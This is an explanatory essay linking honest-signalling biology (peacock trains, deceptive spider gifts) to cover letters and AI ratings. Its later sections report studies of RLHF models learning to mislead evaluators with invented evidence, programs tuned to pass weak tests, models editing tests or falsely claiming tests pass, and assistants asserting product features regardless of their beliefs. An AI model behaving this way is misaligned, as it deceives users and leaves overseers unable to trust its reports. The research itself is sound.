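In honest signalling, a display is a guide to a hidden quality. The peacock's train is the textbook example, although biologists disagree about what it reveals and even about whether peahens care about it. A display that spreads through sensory bias or runaway selection may not be a guide to anything, and a goblin in an answer is no guide to whether the answer is correct.

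In 1994 the British biologist Marion Petrie tested whether a male's train predicts how well his young grow and survive. She assigned peahens to males at random, because in a free-living flock the healthiest females might pair with the most ornamented males, and she raised the young under the same conditions. The young of males with larger eyespots on their trains grew better, and more of them were still alive after two years in an English wildlife park. Peacocks don't help to raise their young, so the obvious explanation is that fathers with better trains passed on better genes. But peahens may also put more resources into their eggs after mating with a male they find attractive, and random pairing can't rule that out.

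Takahashi and colleagues (2008) watched free-ranging peafowl in Japan for seven years and found no sign that peahens preferred elaborate trains. Males with longer or more symmetrical trains, or with more eyespots, did not mate more often. The researchers also noted that trains vary little between males, and doubted that they reliably reflect a male's condition.

A display could predict the survival of the young even if females ignored it, so this result doesn't contradict Petrie's breeding experiment. It does conflict with Petrie's earlier observations in England, where males with more eyespots had mated more. A later experiment by Roslyn Dakin and Robert Montgomerie (2011) may reconcile the two findings. Males mated less after the researchers removed many of their eyespots, but ordinary differences between intact trains did not predict mating success. Peahens may reject a clearly deficient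 train and then choose among the remaining males by something else.

### Why weak males don't cheat

If a good train attracts mates and shows health, weak males would gain by growing one too. Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle to explain why they don't. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) traces how the idea changed. In 1975 Zahavi argued that the display works because it is dangerous, since a male who survives with such a burden has passed a test. In 1977 he made a different proposal, that males adjust their displays to what they can bear. He later added that displays are reliable because they are wasteful.

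Alan Grafen turned the argument into a mathematical model in 1990. In this model, a small increase in display harms a weak male more than a strong one. Each male does best to stop at the point where the harm from any further display would outweigh the benefit of extra matings. Weak males reach that point at a smaller display, so the size of a male's display reveals his quality. Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right, and most biologists agreed.

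The economist Michael Spence had made a similar argument about job applicants in 1973. Employers can't observe ability directly, but able people may need less effort to earn a qualification. If so, a qualification can be worth the effort only for able applicants, and employers can treat it as evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful.

Penn and Számadó accept Grafen's mathematics but not his conclusion. They argue that his model supports Zahavi's 1977 proposal and contradicts the 1975 one. No male in the model wastes anything, because each displays only as much as benefits him. Males display despite the harm it does them, whereas Zahavi thought display evolved because of that harm. The confusion also led biologists to try to test the handicap principle by measuring how much energy honest displays use, when Grafen's model depends on how much more a little extra display would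 harm a weak male than a strong one.

It is also not settled how dangerous ornaments are. White, Latty and Umbers (2023), in *An Invited Reply*, defend their finding that in many contexts sexual displays leave the risk from predators unchanged or even reduce it, though they think added risk is common in the wild.

This dispute is partly about whether to call Grafen's model a handicap model, but there is also a substantive disagreement about whether honest signallers must lose much fitness by signalling. Simple arithmetic helps to settle the second question.

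### Costs that nobody pays

Suppose that any signaller gains 10 if a chooser accepts it, and that choosers accept everyone who displays. A signaller is then better off displaying if it loses less than 10 by doing so.

| Cost to good types | Cost to poor types | Who displays | Does the display reveal quality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | Good types only | Yes |
| 0 | 12 | Good types only | Yes |
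| 1 | 1 | Everyone | No |
| 4 | 6 | Everyone | No |

In the first row, good types gain 6 by displaying, while poor types don't display because they would lose 2. The display is just as honest in the second row, but nobody loses anything by it. Poor types are deterred by a penalty of 12 that they would face only if they cheated. In the third row, everyone can display at so little loss that choosers would do just as well to ignore the display.

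The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the handicap principle. Good types lose 4 by displaying, as in the first row, and poor types lose even more, but the display reveals nothing because poor types can bear the loss. A large loss is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an honest display.

The same holds when quality and display vary by degrees, as Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) show in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. In their model a signaller uses its display to ask for an amount z of something the chooser controls, such as matings or food. For a signaller of a given quality, there is an amount ẑ that the chooser does best to give. The signaller would like more, and its benefit from receiving z is B(z). The display is honest only if asking for ẑ is also the signaller's best option. That happens when the display changes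 the signaller's fitness by

T = D − B′ × (z − ẑ) − (½B″ + ε) × (z − ẑ)²,

where B′ and B″ are the slope and curvature of the benefit at ẑ, and ε is any positive number. (The full formula has further terms, which don't matter close to ẑ.) Adding T to the benefit cancels the slope and the curvature and leaves

fitness = B(ẑ) + D − ε × (z − ẑ)².

This is highest when z equals ẑ, so a signaller that asks for more or less than ẑ does worse. D, the amount that honest signallers gain or lose by displaying, doesn't affect where the peak is. It can be a large loss, zero, or a gain. Számadó and colleagues therefore say that trade-offs, meaning how fitness changes as a signaller exaggerates or understates, keep signals honest.

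The proof shows what is possible once honest displays are established in a population, not how often harmless or beneficial displays evolve. But it does mean that we can't determine whether a peacock's train is honest by measuring how much energy a strong peacock uses on it. We would need to know how much a weak peacock would lose by growing the same train.

Displays can also be honest because some signallers gain more from acceptance than others do. A hungry chick gains more from a meal than a well-fed one, so even if begging takes the same effort for both, it may be worthwhile only for the hungry chick.

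### Partly honest displays

A display may be partly honest when it burdens poor types, but not enough to deter them all. Suppose only a quarter of signallers are good. A chooser gains 5 by accepting a good one and loses 5 by accepting a poor one. Acceptance is still worth 10 to a signaller, but a good signaller now loses 1 by displaying and a poor one loses 4.

If choosers accepted every display, all the poor types would display too, and choosers would do better to accept nobody. But if choosers accepted nobody, no type would gain by displaying. The two sides balance when all the good types display, a third of the poor types join them, and choosers accept 40% of displays. Half of those displaying are then good, so choosers neither gain nor lose on average by accepting. A poor type that displays gains 4 on average from the chance of being accepted and loses 4 by making the display, so it can't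 do better by changing its behaviour.

Game theorists call this a hybrid equilibrium. The display is informative, since it raises the chance that a signaller is good from 25% to 50%, but half of all displays come from poor types.

Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, asked whether full or partial honesty is more likely to evolve. In their game, a chick may be needy or healthy, and its parent decides whether to feed it. They generated 1,000 versions in which fully honest begging was possible but reduced the chick's fitness, and ran each from 1,000 random starting populations. In almost half of the versions, very few populations ended up fully honest. Partial honesty evolved significantly more often, both in a matching set of games where begging reduced fitness less and in games where chicks had two signals, one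 of which reduced fitness more than the other.

Kane and Zollman drew the costs and benefits at random, so these frequencies are not estimates for real animals. But if partial honesty is the usual outcome, we should expect ornaments to be a real but weak guide to quality.

### How much ornaments reveal

The largest survey of the evidence, by Pollo, Lagisz and colleagues (2024), finds roughly that. *Synthesis of nature's extravaganza*, since published in *Ecology Letters*, combined 7,428 results on 375 species from the data behind 41 earlier meta-analyses. It reports how strongly the conspicuousness of displays that researchers believed to attract mates, such as bright plumage and complex songs, correlated with other features of the animal.

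The last column of this table converts each correlation, r, into the chance that the more conspicuous of two animals also does better on the other measure. The formula is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, which assumes both measures follow bell curves.

| Measure | Average correlation (r) | Chance that the more conspicuous animal does better |
|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness to mates | 0.33 | 61% |
| Quality of territory | 0.24 | 58% |
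| Bodily condition and health, all measures | 0.17 | 56% |
| Survival or quality of offspring | 0.16 | 55% |
| Resistance to parasites | 0.12 | 54% |
| Own survival | 0.11 | 54% |
| Parental care | 0.08 | 53% |

A female who always picked the more conspicuous of two males would therefore get the one in better condition about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if she picked at random. That difference could still matter over many generations. The original form of the handicap principle is hard to reconcile with the survival figures, since males with more conspicuous displays tend to live slightly longer. The displays could nonetheless be harmful, because strong males may survive despite them.

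These averages may be too high. Pollo and colleagues found signs that journals had published too many positive results on condition and on benefits to the animals and their mates. But some of the displays may not attract mates, which would lower the averages. More attractive displays also tended to be more closely related to condition, though few species had data on both.

In *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution* (2025), the same team checked the earlier meta-analyses by extracting 5,703 results again from the original studies. They found many discrepancies, but these were small and didn't change the conclusions. This kind of check can't recover unpublished studies.

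Textbooks present the male house sparrow's black bib as an honest sign of dominance that rivals respond to. In *Meta-analysis challenges a textbook example of status signalling and demonstrates publication bias*, Sánchez-Tójar, Nakagawa and colleagues (2018) added six unpublished data sets to 13 published studies. The overall relationship between bib size and dominance was weak and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the unpublished data alone, it was close to zero.

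Pollo and colleagues' survey partly meets Richard Prum's demand for evidence that ornaments indicate health. But it doesn't show why the preference for ornaments evolved. A display that spread by runaway selection might also grow larger on healthy males, because they have more resources to put into it.

### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

Employers choosing among job applicants face much the same problem as peahens, and language models suddenly made one of the applicants' displays, the cover letter, almost effortless to produce. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a brief letter. Their data covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, near the middle of that period.

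Galdin and Silbert measured how well each letter suited its job by giving Meta's Llama 4 Maverick the letter and the job post and having it score nine questions from 0 to 2. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the post and understood the task. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. The tailoring questions counted double, and a letter scored zero on them if it was almost identical to another by the same worker. The final scale ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores differed from a human reader's by no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

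Before ChatGPT, employers valued tailored letters highly. Raising a letter's score by one standard deviation helped a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26, on jobs where prices ran from $30 to $250. Scores on the general questions made no significant difference by themselves, so employers apparently didn't place much value on good English or a professional manner.

Employers had reason to care about tailoring. Workers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored letters, and this held even among letters by the same person. They were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average application took less than a minute and a half, so the display was informative even though it took little effort. This fits the argument about trade-offs, because a small effort can separate good workers from poor ones if only the good ones find it worthwhile.

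After ChatGPT's release, the letters' scores rose, but employers responded less to those scores. The table compares letters from before the release with letters from the last four months of the data.

| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (0 to 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut worth as much as one standard deviation of score | $26 | $15 |
| Did the score predict a five-star job? | Yes | No |
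| Did time spent predict a five-star job? | Yes | Yes |

Letters that workers wrote with the website's own AI tool had an average score of 11.9 and were 155 words long, compared with 89 words before ChatGPT. Among these letters, the ones that took more time scored lower. The time a worker spent still predicted good work, but employers can't see that time, and the letter no longer showed it.

The letters' scores were more spread out than before, so employers could still tell a tailored letter from a generic one, but the difference was no longer useful. The remaining $15 suggests that some employers were slow to notice this or liked tailored letters for other reasons.

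Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found a similar result on the same website, using different jobs and a simpler measure of tailoring, the overlap in wording between the letter and the job post. They focused on the months around April 2023, when the website introduced its AI tool for paying members. The correlation between tailoring and an employer's reply fell by 52%, and it fell more among experienced employers.

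It also dropped for letters that workers had written without the tool. Employers couldn't tell which letters were written with AI, so workers who still wrote their own lost much of the credit for it. Workers who had previously tailored their letters least gained the most from using AI.

Employers turned instead to workers' records on the website, and the correlation between a worker's reputation score and getting a reply rose by 22%. A record of finished jobs is harder to fake than a letter, but an able newcomer doesn't have one.

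### Who gained and who lost

Many things changed on the website between 2021 and 2024, so the before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of losing the signal. Galdin and Silbert therefore modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT. They estimated each worker's ability and the lowest price that would make a job worthwhile for them, which they call the worker's cost. Then they simulated the same market without cover letters.

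In the original market, scores and ability had a correlation of 0.55. By the conversion used for ornaments, the better-tailored of two letters would come from the more able worker about 69% of the time. The cover letter was a much better guide to ability than the average ornament is to health, although ability here is an estimate from the model, not a direct measurement.

Without letters, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Price also made a difference:

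| Workers | Change in how often employers hired them |
|---|---|
| High ability, low cost | −15% |
| High ability, high cost | −24% |
| Low ability, low cost | +14% |
| Low ability, high cost | +39% |

Able but expensive workers lost the most, because they had used good letters to justify their prices. Incompetent and expensive workers gained the most in percentage terms, though employers still rarely hired them.

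Wages fell by about 5%, and workers as a group were 4% worse off even though they no longer spent time on letters. Employers were very slightly better off, because they paid less for the less able people they hired.

The simulation removes the signal completely, but real employers in 2024 still gave letters some weight. Cui and colleagues found no overall change in hiring or wages in the months after the AI tool arrived. Although that is a short period, the finding suggests that the simulated losses show what might happen if letters became worthless, rather than what has already happened.

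### What honest signalling predicts for rated text

A language model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and can make either as long and as confident as raters like. Honest signalling therefore predicts that fluency, length and confidence will stop indicating quality once any model can produce them whatever the content. They belong in the third row of the worked example, where the display costs 1 for both types. A lack of fluency may still rule out very weak models, as a badly damaged train rules out a peacock, but that doesn't help a rater choose between two fluent answers.

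The theory doesn't predict that raters will stop liking these features. Employers on Freelancer.com eventually found out whether the job got done, and the experienced ones adjusted most. Raters who never learn which answer was correct don't get that feedback, so they may keep liking a feature after it has stopped indicating quality. The steady preference for longer answers on Chatbot Arena would fit this, though they may still be better on average.

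People's confidence is partly honest because others remember their mistakes. *How online misinformation works* (Marsili, 2025) describes the trade-off for speakers. Saying "certainly" is more persuasive than saying "maybe", but it damages the speaker's reputation more if the claim turns out to be false. This penalty falls only on confident people who are wrong, much like the cost of 12 in the second row. Training on ratings can remove it, because a confident error that the rater doesn't notice gets as high a rating as a confident true claim.

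An invented example shows how quickly this could spoil the signal. Suppose a model answers half of people's questions correctly and the rest incorrectly. At first it sounds confident in 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so two-thirds of its confident answers are right. Raters can't tell which answers are right, and they give confident ones an extra unit of reward. If developers set the KL penalty's β at 0.5, the ideal result of training multiplies the odds of a confident answer by about 7.4 on every question.

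The model now sounds confident in 97% of its right answers and 83% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but a confident answer is right only 54% of the time. Hedges are now rare but a slightly better warning, since 84% of hedged answers are wrong, up from 75%. The penalty for hedging that Fein and colleagues found in reward models would push a model in this direction.

### Proofs and tests

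Some displays should keep their value however well models write. The biologist John Maynard Smith used the term "index" for a display that is honest because a low-quality individual cannot produce it at all. A machine-checked proof comes close to this. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so elegant prose can't get an invalid argument accepted. Similarly, a program that only looks correct will often fail a well-designed test. These displays can be honest even if a model with the right answer produces them easily, as long as a model without it can't produce them.

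Even these displays can mislead, because a checker compares an answer with a formal statement, not with what the reader meant. Someone has to translate the question into the checker's language, and a small mistake can change what is being proved. For example, any claim about all numbers that are both even and odd is true, because there are no such numbers. The checker would accept a proof of it, and a hurried reader might think the proof had established something meaningful.

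Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include. If a test of whether a program recognises prime numbers tries only 7, 9, 11 and 15, a program that stores those four answers will pass. If a model can edit the test, changing it may be easier than fixing the program. A program can also pass every test while being insecure or impossible for anyone else to maintain. A developer who rewards only test results may neglect security and maintainability, much as an employer who looks only at past jobs overlooks good newcomers.

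A reader may also mistake a report of a check for the check itself. A model can write "all tests pass" just as easily when the tests have failed. To get a display that is hard to fake, the reader has to run the tests or see the result from a program that the model could not alter.

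## The spider's worthless gift: deception and its limits

A false report that all the tests passed can win approval until somebody runs them, and some male spiders also benefit from deception that takes time to detect. In the European nursery web spider, *Pisaura mirabilis*, a courting male usually brings the female an insect wrapped in white silk. She eats it while he transfers sperm with his pedipalps, a pair of small limbs near the mouth. But some males wrap an empty insect skin or a piece of plant instead. Males of *Paratrechalea ornata*, which lives along South American streams, do the same. In both species, females accept worthless gifts about as often as food, apparently because they can't tell what is inside until they start to feed. Biologists call this deception without assuming that the spider intends it.

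### Flies, cotton wool and nothing

In *Worthless donations*, Albo, Winther and colleagues (2011) measured what a *Pisaura* male gains by cheating. They ran 20 trials in each of four treatments, using only virgin spiders. One group of males received an ordinary housefly to wrap, another received two smaller flies raised on a protein-rich diet, and a third received nothing. The researchers offered the fourth group a cotton ball, a dried flower head and the remains of a fly that another spider had eaten. Thirteen of these males made a gift, usually from the cotton, which looks much like a silk parcel.

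| Gift | Males that mated | Females that kept the gift | Eggs that hatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-rich flies | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 66% (12 egg sacs) |
| Ordinary fly | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 50% (11 egg sacs) |
| Worthless item | 12 of 13 | 1 of 12 | 48% (8 egg sacs) |
| None | 9 of 20 | – | 33% (3 egg sacs) |

Males with a worthless gift were therefore nearly as likely to mate as males with a fly, and about twice as likely as males with no gift. The females tried to eat the cotton, which was wet with digestive fluid afterwards, but all except one abandoned it.

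Albo and colleagues conclude that females ended matings sooner when the gift was worthless. Total mating time was about 20% shorter than when the gift was a fly, but the difference was not statistically significant. Males with worthless gifts did spend significantly less time transferring sperm, and males without a gift spent even less. Since *Pisaura* females mate with several males, a male that gives a worthless gift probably fathers fewer young per mating, though this experiment didn't test paternity.

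The deceived females did not do measurably worse than the others. The researchers report lower hatching success only for females that received no gift at all, and that figure comes from just three egg sacs. Each female had regular meals and received at most one gift, so one missing fly was unlikely to make much difference.

### How common is cheating?

Biologists often say that about 70% of gifts are nutritious in *Pisaura* and about 70% are worthless in *Paratrechalea*. *Worthless and Nutritive Nuptial Gifts* (Albo and Peretti, 2015) gives both figures, but the evidence for the *Pisaura* figure is thin, and populations of the same species differ a great deal.

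| Population | Gifts collected | Worthless |
|---|---|---|
| *Pisaura*, sample in the 2011 paper | 16 | 38% |
| *Pisaura*, Munich | 113 | 58% |
| *Paratrechalea*, Minas (Uruguay) | 99 | 38% |
| *Paratrechalea*, Queguay (Uruguay) | 52 | 96% |

The Munich count comes from Ghislandi, Beyer and colleagues (2017), *Silk wrapping of nuptial gifts aids cheating behaviour in male spiders*, and the Uruguayan counts come from Albo, Pavón-Peláez and colleagues (2023), *Stressful environments favor deceptive alternative mating tactics to become dominant*. Albo, Pavón-Peláez and colleagues attribute the difference between Minas and Queguay to food, since Minas had about six times as much prey per spider. A male short of food has good reason to eat what he catches and wrap the leftovers.

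But hunger can't be the whole explanation. When the same team raised Minas males in the laboratory, 95% of the well-fed ones made worthless gifts, compared with 60% of the poorly fed ones. In *Beyond the prey*, Pavón-Peláez, Franco-Trecu and colleagues (2022) repeatedly offered 18 *Paratrechalea* males both a live fly and dry insect skins, and 18 of the 71 gifts they made were worthless. In Munich, the males carrying worthless gifts were in no worse condition than the rest. Males that ate more of their prey before wrapping it also gained more weight, so they got a meal from cheating as well as a chance to mate.

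In both species, males put more silk on worthless gifts. The extra silk may hide the contents or keep the female feeding for longer. It may also reflect how well fed the male is, because when Ghislandi and colleagues left males overnight with a cricket, the well-fed ones used more than twice as much silk as the poorly fed ones. A gift could therefore be useless as food but still a partly honest display. But Albo, Toft and Bilde found in 2012 that *Pisaura* females ignored this information when choosing mates.

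### When the female finds out

A *Pisaura* mating lasts about 70 minutes, so a female has time to discover that her gift is inedible and cut the mating short. A *Paratrechalea* mating lasts about one minute, while eating a housefly takes one to four hours, so the male has finished before the female can tell what she has accepted.

She might still penalise him by storing less of his sperm. Albo and Peretti let 22 *Paratrechalea* males mate with a fly as a gift and 17 with an insect skin, then counted the sperm in the females four hours later and found no significant difference. The matings with worthless gifts had lasted longer, 0.99 minutes on average compared with 0.72, and longer matings usually leave more sperm. The females may therefore have stored a smaller share of the cheats' sperm, but the groups were too small to show it. In the 2023 experiments, the type of gift had no detectable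 effect on which of two males fathered a female's young.

Perhaps *Paratrechalea* females don't mate to get food. Pandulli-Alonso, Quaglia and Albo (2017), in *Females of a gift-giving spider do not trade sex for food gifts*, tested this by offering 64 females a male every two days until they laid eggs. One group was well fed and met males with flies, another was well fed and met males with worthless gifts, and the third ate only the flies that males brought. If females mated to get food, the hungry ones should have accepted more males. The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they mated, although the difference was close to significant (p = 0.06). In *Pisaura*, by contrast, poorly fed females mate about twice as often as well-fed ones.

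The contents still affected the females' reproduction. Among well-fed females, those that received flies laid sooner and produced more eggs than those that received worthless gifts. The 2023 study also found that deception reduced the number of young at Minas, but not at Queguay, where the spiders are smaller and may need less food.

### Why cheating doesn't destroy the signal

Worthless gifts can persist alongside real ones while females still care about gifts. The following invented numbers illustrate how. An uninterrupted mating is worth 10 to a male. Giving away a fly reduces this by 3, and wrapping something worthless reduces it by 1. A male with no gift gets 3 on average, because many females refuse him. Suppose that females interrupt cheats more readily as cheating becomes more common, so that a cheat loses 5% of the mating's value when 10% of gifts are worthless, 20% when 40% are,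 and 40% when 80% are.

| Share of gifts that are worthless | Payoff with a fly | Payoff with a worthless gift | Payoff with no gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 8.5 | 3 |
| 40% | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 80% | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Cheating does better than honesty when it is rare and worse when it is common, so the population settles at 40% cheating. But even at 80%, a worthless gift is better than none, so a male that has failed to catch a fly should still wrap something.

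Similarly, suppose a fly benefits the female by 5 units and an extra mating harms her by 1. Accepting gifts then benefits her on average as long as more than a fifth of them contain food, so a preference for gifts can persist even when many males cheat.

This balance depends on females discovering the contents in time. If they never do, a cheat gets 9 however common cheating becomes, so males should stop giving flies. That has nearly happened at Queguay, where 96% of gifts are worthless, so food can hardly explain why females there would still prefer males with gifts. They may gain something else, such as sons that are good at getting mates, or the preference may do them too little harm for selection to remove it.

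Ghislandi and colleagues note that theory predicts cheating should be rare, which doesn't fit their count in Munich. They suggest that where females mate with many males, a male gains little from a long mating and may do better with several matings that each take little effort. Pavón-Peláez and colleagues consider it an open question why both kinds of gift persist. To settle it, researchers would need to measure how a cheat's success changes as cheats become more common.

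### The fiddler crab's regrown claw

A male fiddler crab has one enormous claw, which he waves at females and uses to fight other males. If he loses it, he can grow another that is about as long but lighter and weaker. In *Dishonest signalling in a fiddler crab* (2000), Patricia Backwell and colleagues reported that females of *Uca annulipes* found males with regrown claws as attractive as males with original ones. In some populations, up to 44% of males had a regrown claw.

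A male crab deceives differently from a spider, because he can't choose what sort of claw to grow. The number of regrown claws therefore depends partly on how often males lose the original. A female never receives the claw, so mating doesn't reveal its weakness to her as feeding reveals an empty gift. Rivals are more likely to discover the weakness, because they fight. A claw's size usually indicates its strength, but in an Australian species, Simon Lailvaux and colleagues (2009) found that regrown claws closed with less force than originals of the same size.

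### Do choosers become harder to impress?

Deceived choosers might evolve resistance. In *Chase-Away Sexual Selection* (1998), Brett Holland and William Rice proposed that this resistance can drive displays to extremes. A male display first exploits a taste that females already have, and leads them to mate more often, or with worse males, than is good for them. Selection then favours females that respond less to the display. Males need a stronger display to get the same response, which favours still more resistant females, and so on.

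Displays grow in this process as they do in Fisher's runaway, but females' taste for them weakens instead of strengthening. Chase-away therefore predicts that females should respond less to a display their species has had for a long time than to one it never had. Some fish fit this prediction. In 1998 Alexandra Basolo found that females of a swordless relative of the green swordtail preferred males with artificial swords more strongly than female swordtails did. But in Ron's frogs, the females with the strongest taste for chucks belong to species whose males chuck. That counts against chase-away in those frogs, though not in species where choosing by the display does females more harm.

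The best experimental support comes from fruit flies. For 47 generations, Holland and Rice (1999) gave each female a single, randomly assigned mate, which removed most of the conflict between the sexes. Males evolved to harm their mates less, and females became less resistant to harm. This shows that males and females can evolve against each other, but it doesn't show that resistance makes ornaments grow.

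The evidence that female spiders evolve resistance to worthless gifts is mixed. Ghislandi and colleagues suggest an arms race in which males add silk and females evolve to be less easily deceived by it. The hungry *Paratrechalea* females that didn't mate more often might be an example of such resistance. But Pandulli-Alonso and colleagues point out that scarce food could explain both the frequent cheating and the females' behaviour, and a comparison of two species can't separate the explanations. Gifts also still matter to *Paratrechalea* females. *Evolution of worthless gifts is favoured by male condition and prey access* reports that already-mated females consistently rejected males that had none.

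### Ratings given too early

A rater who picks the better of two answers before using either is in much the same position as a female spider accepting a wrapped gift. Empty but well-presented answers should therefore spread. They should spread most where checking takes much longer than rating, as with legal advice or a long program, and least where a reader can spot a mistake at a glance.

A worthless gift works better than no gift, which suggests that the problem should be worst on questions a model can't answer correctly. If raters mark down "I don't know", the model will do better with a plausible wrong answer, even if correct answers earn the highest ratings. In the illustration, the penalty for cheating increases as cheating becomes more common, which limits it. That limit would be missing with a reward model that developers train once and don't update.

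Empty answers should become less common if people rate answers after relying on them, but only if those ratings affect training. A user who finds the next day that a program doesn't work, but never changes the original rating, has discovered the deception too late, as a *Paratrechalea* female does. Researchers could test the prediction by having people rate the same answers twice, first after reading them and again after relying on them. Ratings should fall more for polished wrong answers than for plain correct ones.

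## Wrong answers that win approval

If raters accept answers the way female spiders accept wrapped gifts, training on their ratings should make a model's wrong answers harder to recognise. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) were the first to test this directly with human evaluators, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

### More convincing, but no more correct

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks whose correct answers they already knew. One was to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and to argue for the choice. The other was to write a program that solved a difficult problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

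They trained two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. For the passages, they used two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's verdicts on similar arguments. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a third, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people checking programs had typically written two or three simple tests of their own.

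The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage and ten to judge a program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. For each task they judged answers to 250 questions without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

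| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness hardly changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing. With the reward model trained on verdicts, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance, with 58.5% of their judgments wrong.

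Carelessness doesn't explain why evaluators approved these wrong answers. They used the full three minutes on the passages with either model, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one. The trained model's wrong arguments were more consistent and cited more persuasive evidence, some of it invented. Its wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests evaluators wrote.

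Wen and colleagues also trained versions of the models with a reward for correctness. The models' answers became more accurate, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the other rewards. The larger rise was therefore probably due to the approval-like rewards rather than to reinforcement learning in general.

### Objections to the experiment

The evaluators had three minutes for a passage that most people would need about fifteen minutes to read. Some haste is realistic, since people who rate chatbots online may spend only a minute on an answer. But the correct answers came from readers without a time limit, so more time would probably have made the evaluators somewhat less likely to approve wrong answers.

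The models were also weak. Before RLHF, the model that answered questions about passages picked the right one of two options only about 52% of the time. A model that can't find the right answer can raise its reward only by arguing better, whereas a stronger model might also raise it by answering correctly more often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a more serious problem in the code. The training program cut each passage to about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and rated 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage at all, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the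 model learned to choose the same letter for about 98% of questions.

They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had ended at about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, entirely to the missing text. Another of their runs contradicts this. When they kept the newer model and prompts but went back to the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but the pattern still disappeared, so the change of model or prompts must have mattered too. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know whether the corrected model's remaining wrong answers had become more convincing.

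Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check everything either. If so, the two experiments fit together fairly well. Training against a reward model without access to the passage, which is like a female spider that can't see through the silk, produced persuasive wrong answers, while training against one that could check the passage produced more correct answers. The remaining disagreement is over how often developers train under conditions as poor as the original ones, which neither experiment measured.

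The programming result is more reliable, though it has flaws too. The training program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment.

### Measuring indifference to truth

A model can also mislead people with vague or selective statements that are not strictly wrong. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech meant to influence people without regard to whether it is true. This differs from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth to contradict it.

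To measure this indifference, they compare what a model claims with what they call its belief. They ask the model directly whether a product has a certain feature and record the probability it assigns to "yes". Another language model then reads what the first one told a customer and records whether it claimed the feature. The Bullshit Index is

index = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between those probabilities and the claims, with a claim scored 1 if the model says the product has the feature and 0 if it says it doesn't. The vertical bars mean that the sign of r is ignored. An index near 1 means that the claims have little to do with the beliefs. In this invented example, a model gives four products probabilities of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% of having a feature.

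| What the model claims about the four products | r | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no, no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes, yes, yes, no | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Yes, no, yes, no | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| No, no, yes, yes | −0.99 | 0.01 |

The model in the last row lies consistently but gets the same low index as the honest model in the first row, so the index measures indifference to the truth rather than falsehood.

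The main experiment used a simulated shop. The assistant could see a table of product features, but the customer could see only prices. In each scenario, Liang and colleagues varied whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or came with no information about it. The next table shows how often one small model, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the product had the feature.

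| What the assistant's table showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by about 0.29. The model's answers to the direct questions had not worsened in the same way, so Liang and colleagues conclude that it had mostly stopped reporting the truth rather than lost the ability to identify it. False claims were most common where the table had no information, which fits the prediction drawn from the spiders that plausible answers should replace "I don't know".

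The paper calls the training RLHF, but it used no human ratings. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers and judged the assistant. The experiment shows what happens when a judge rewards immediate satisfaction, but it can't show that human raters would have rewarded the same claims as strongly.

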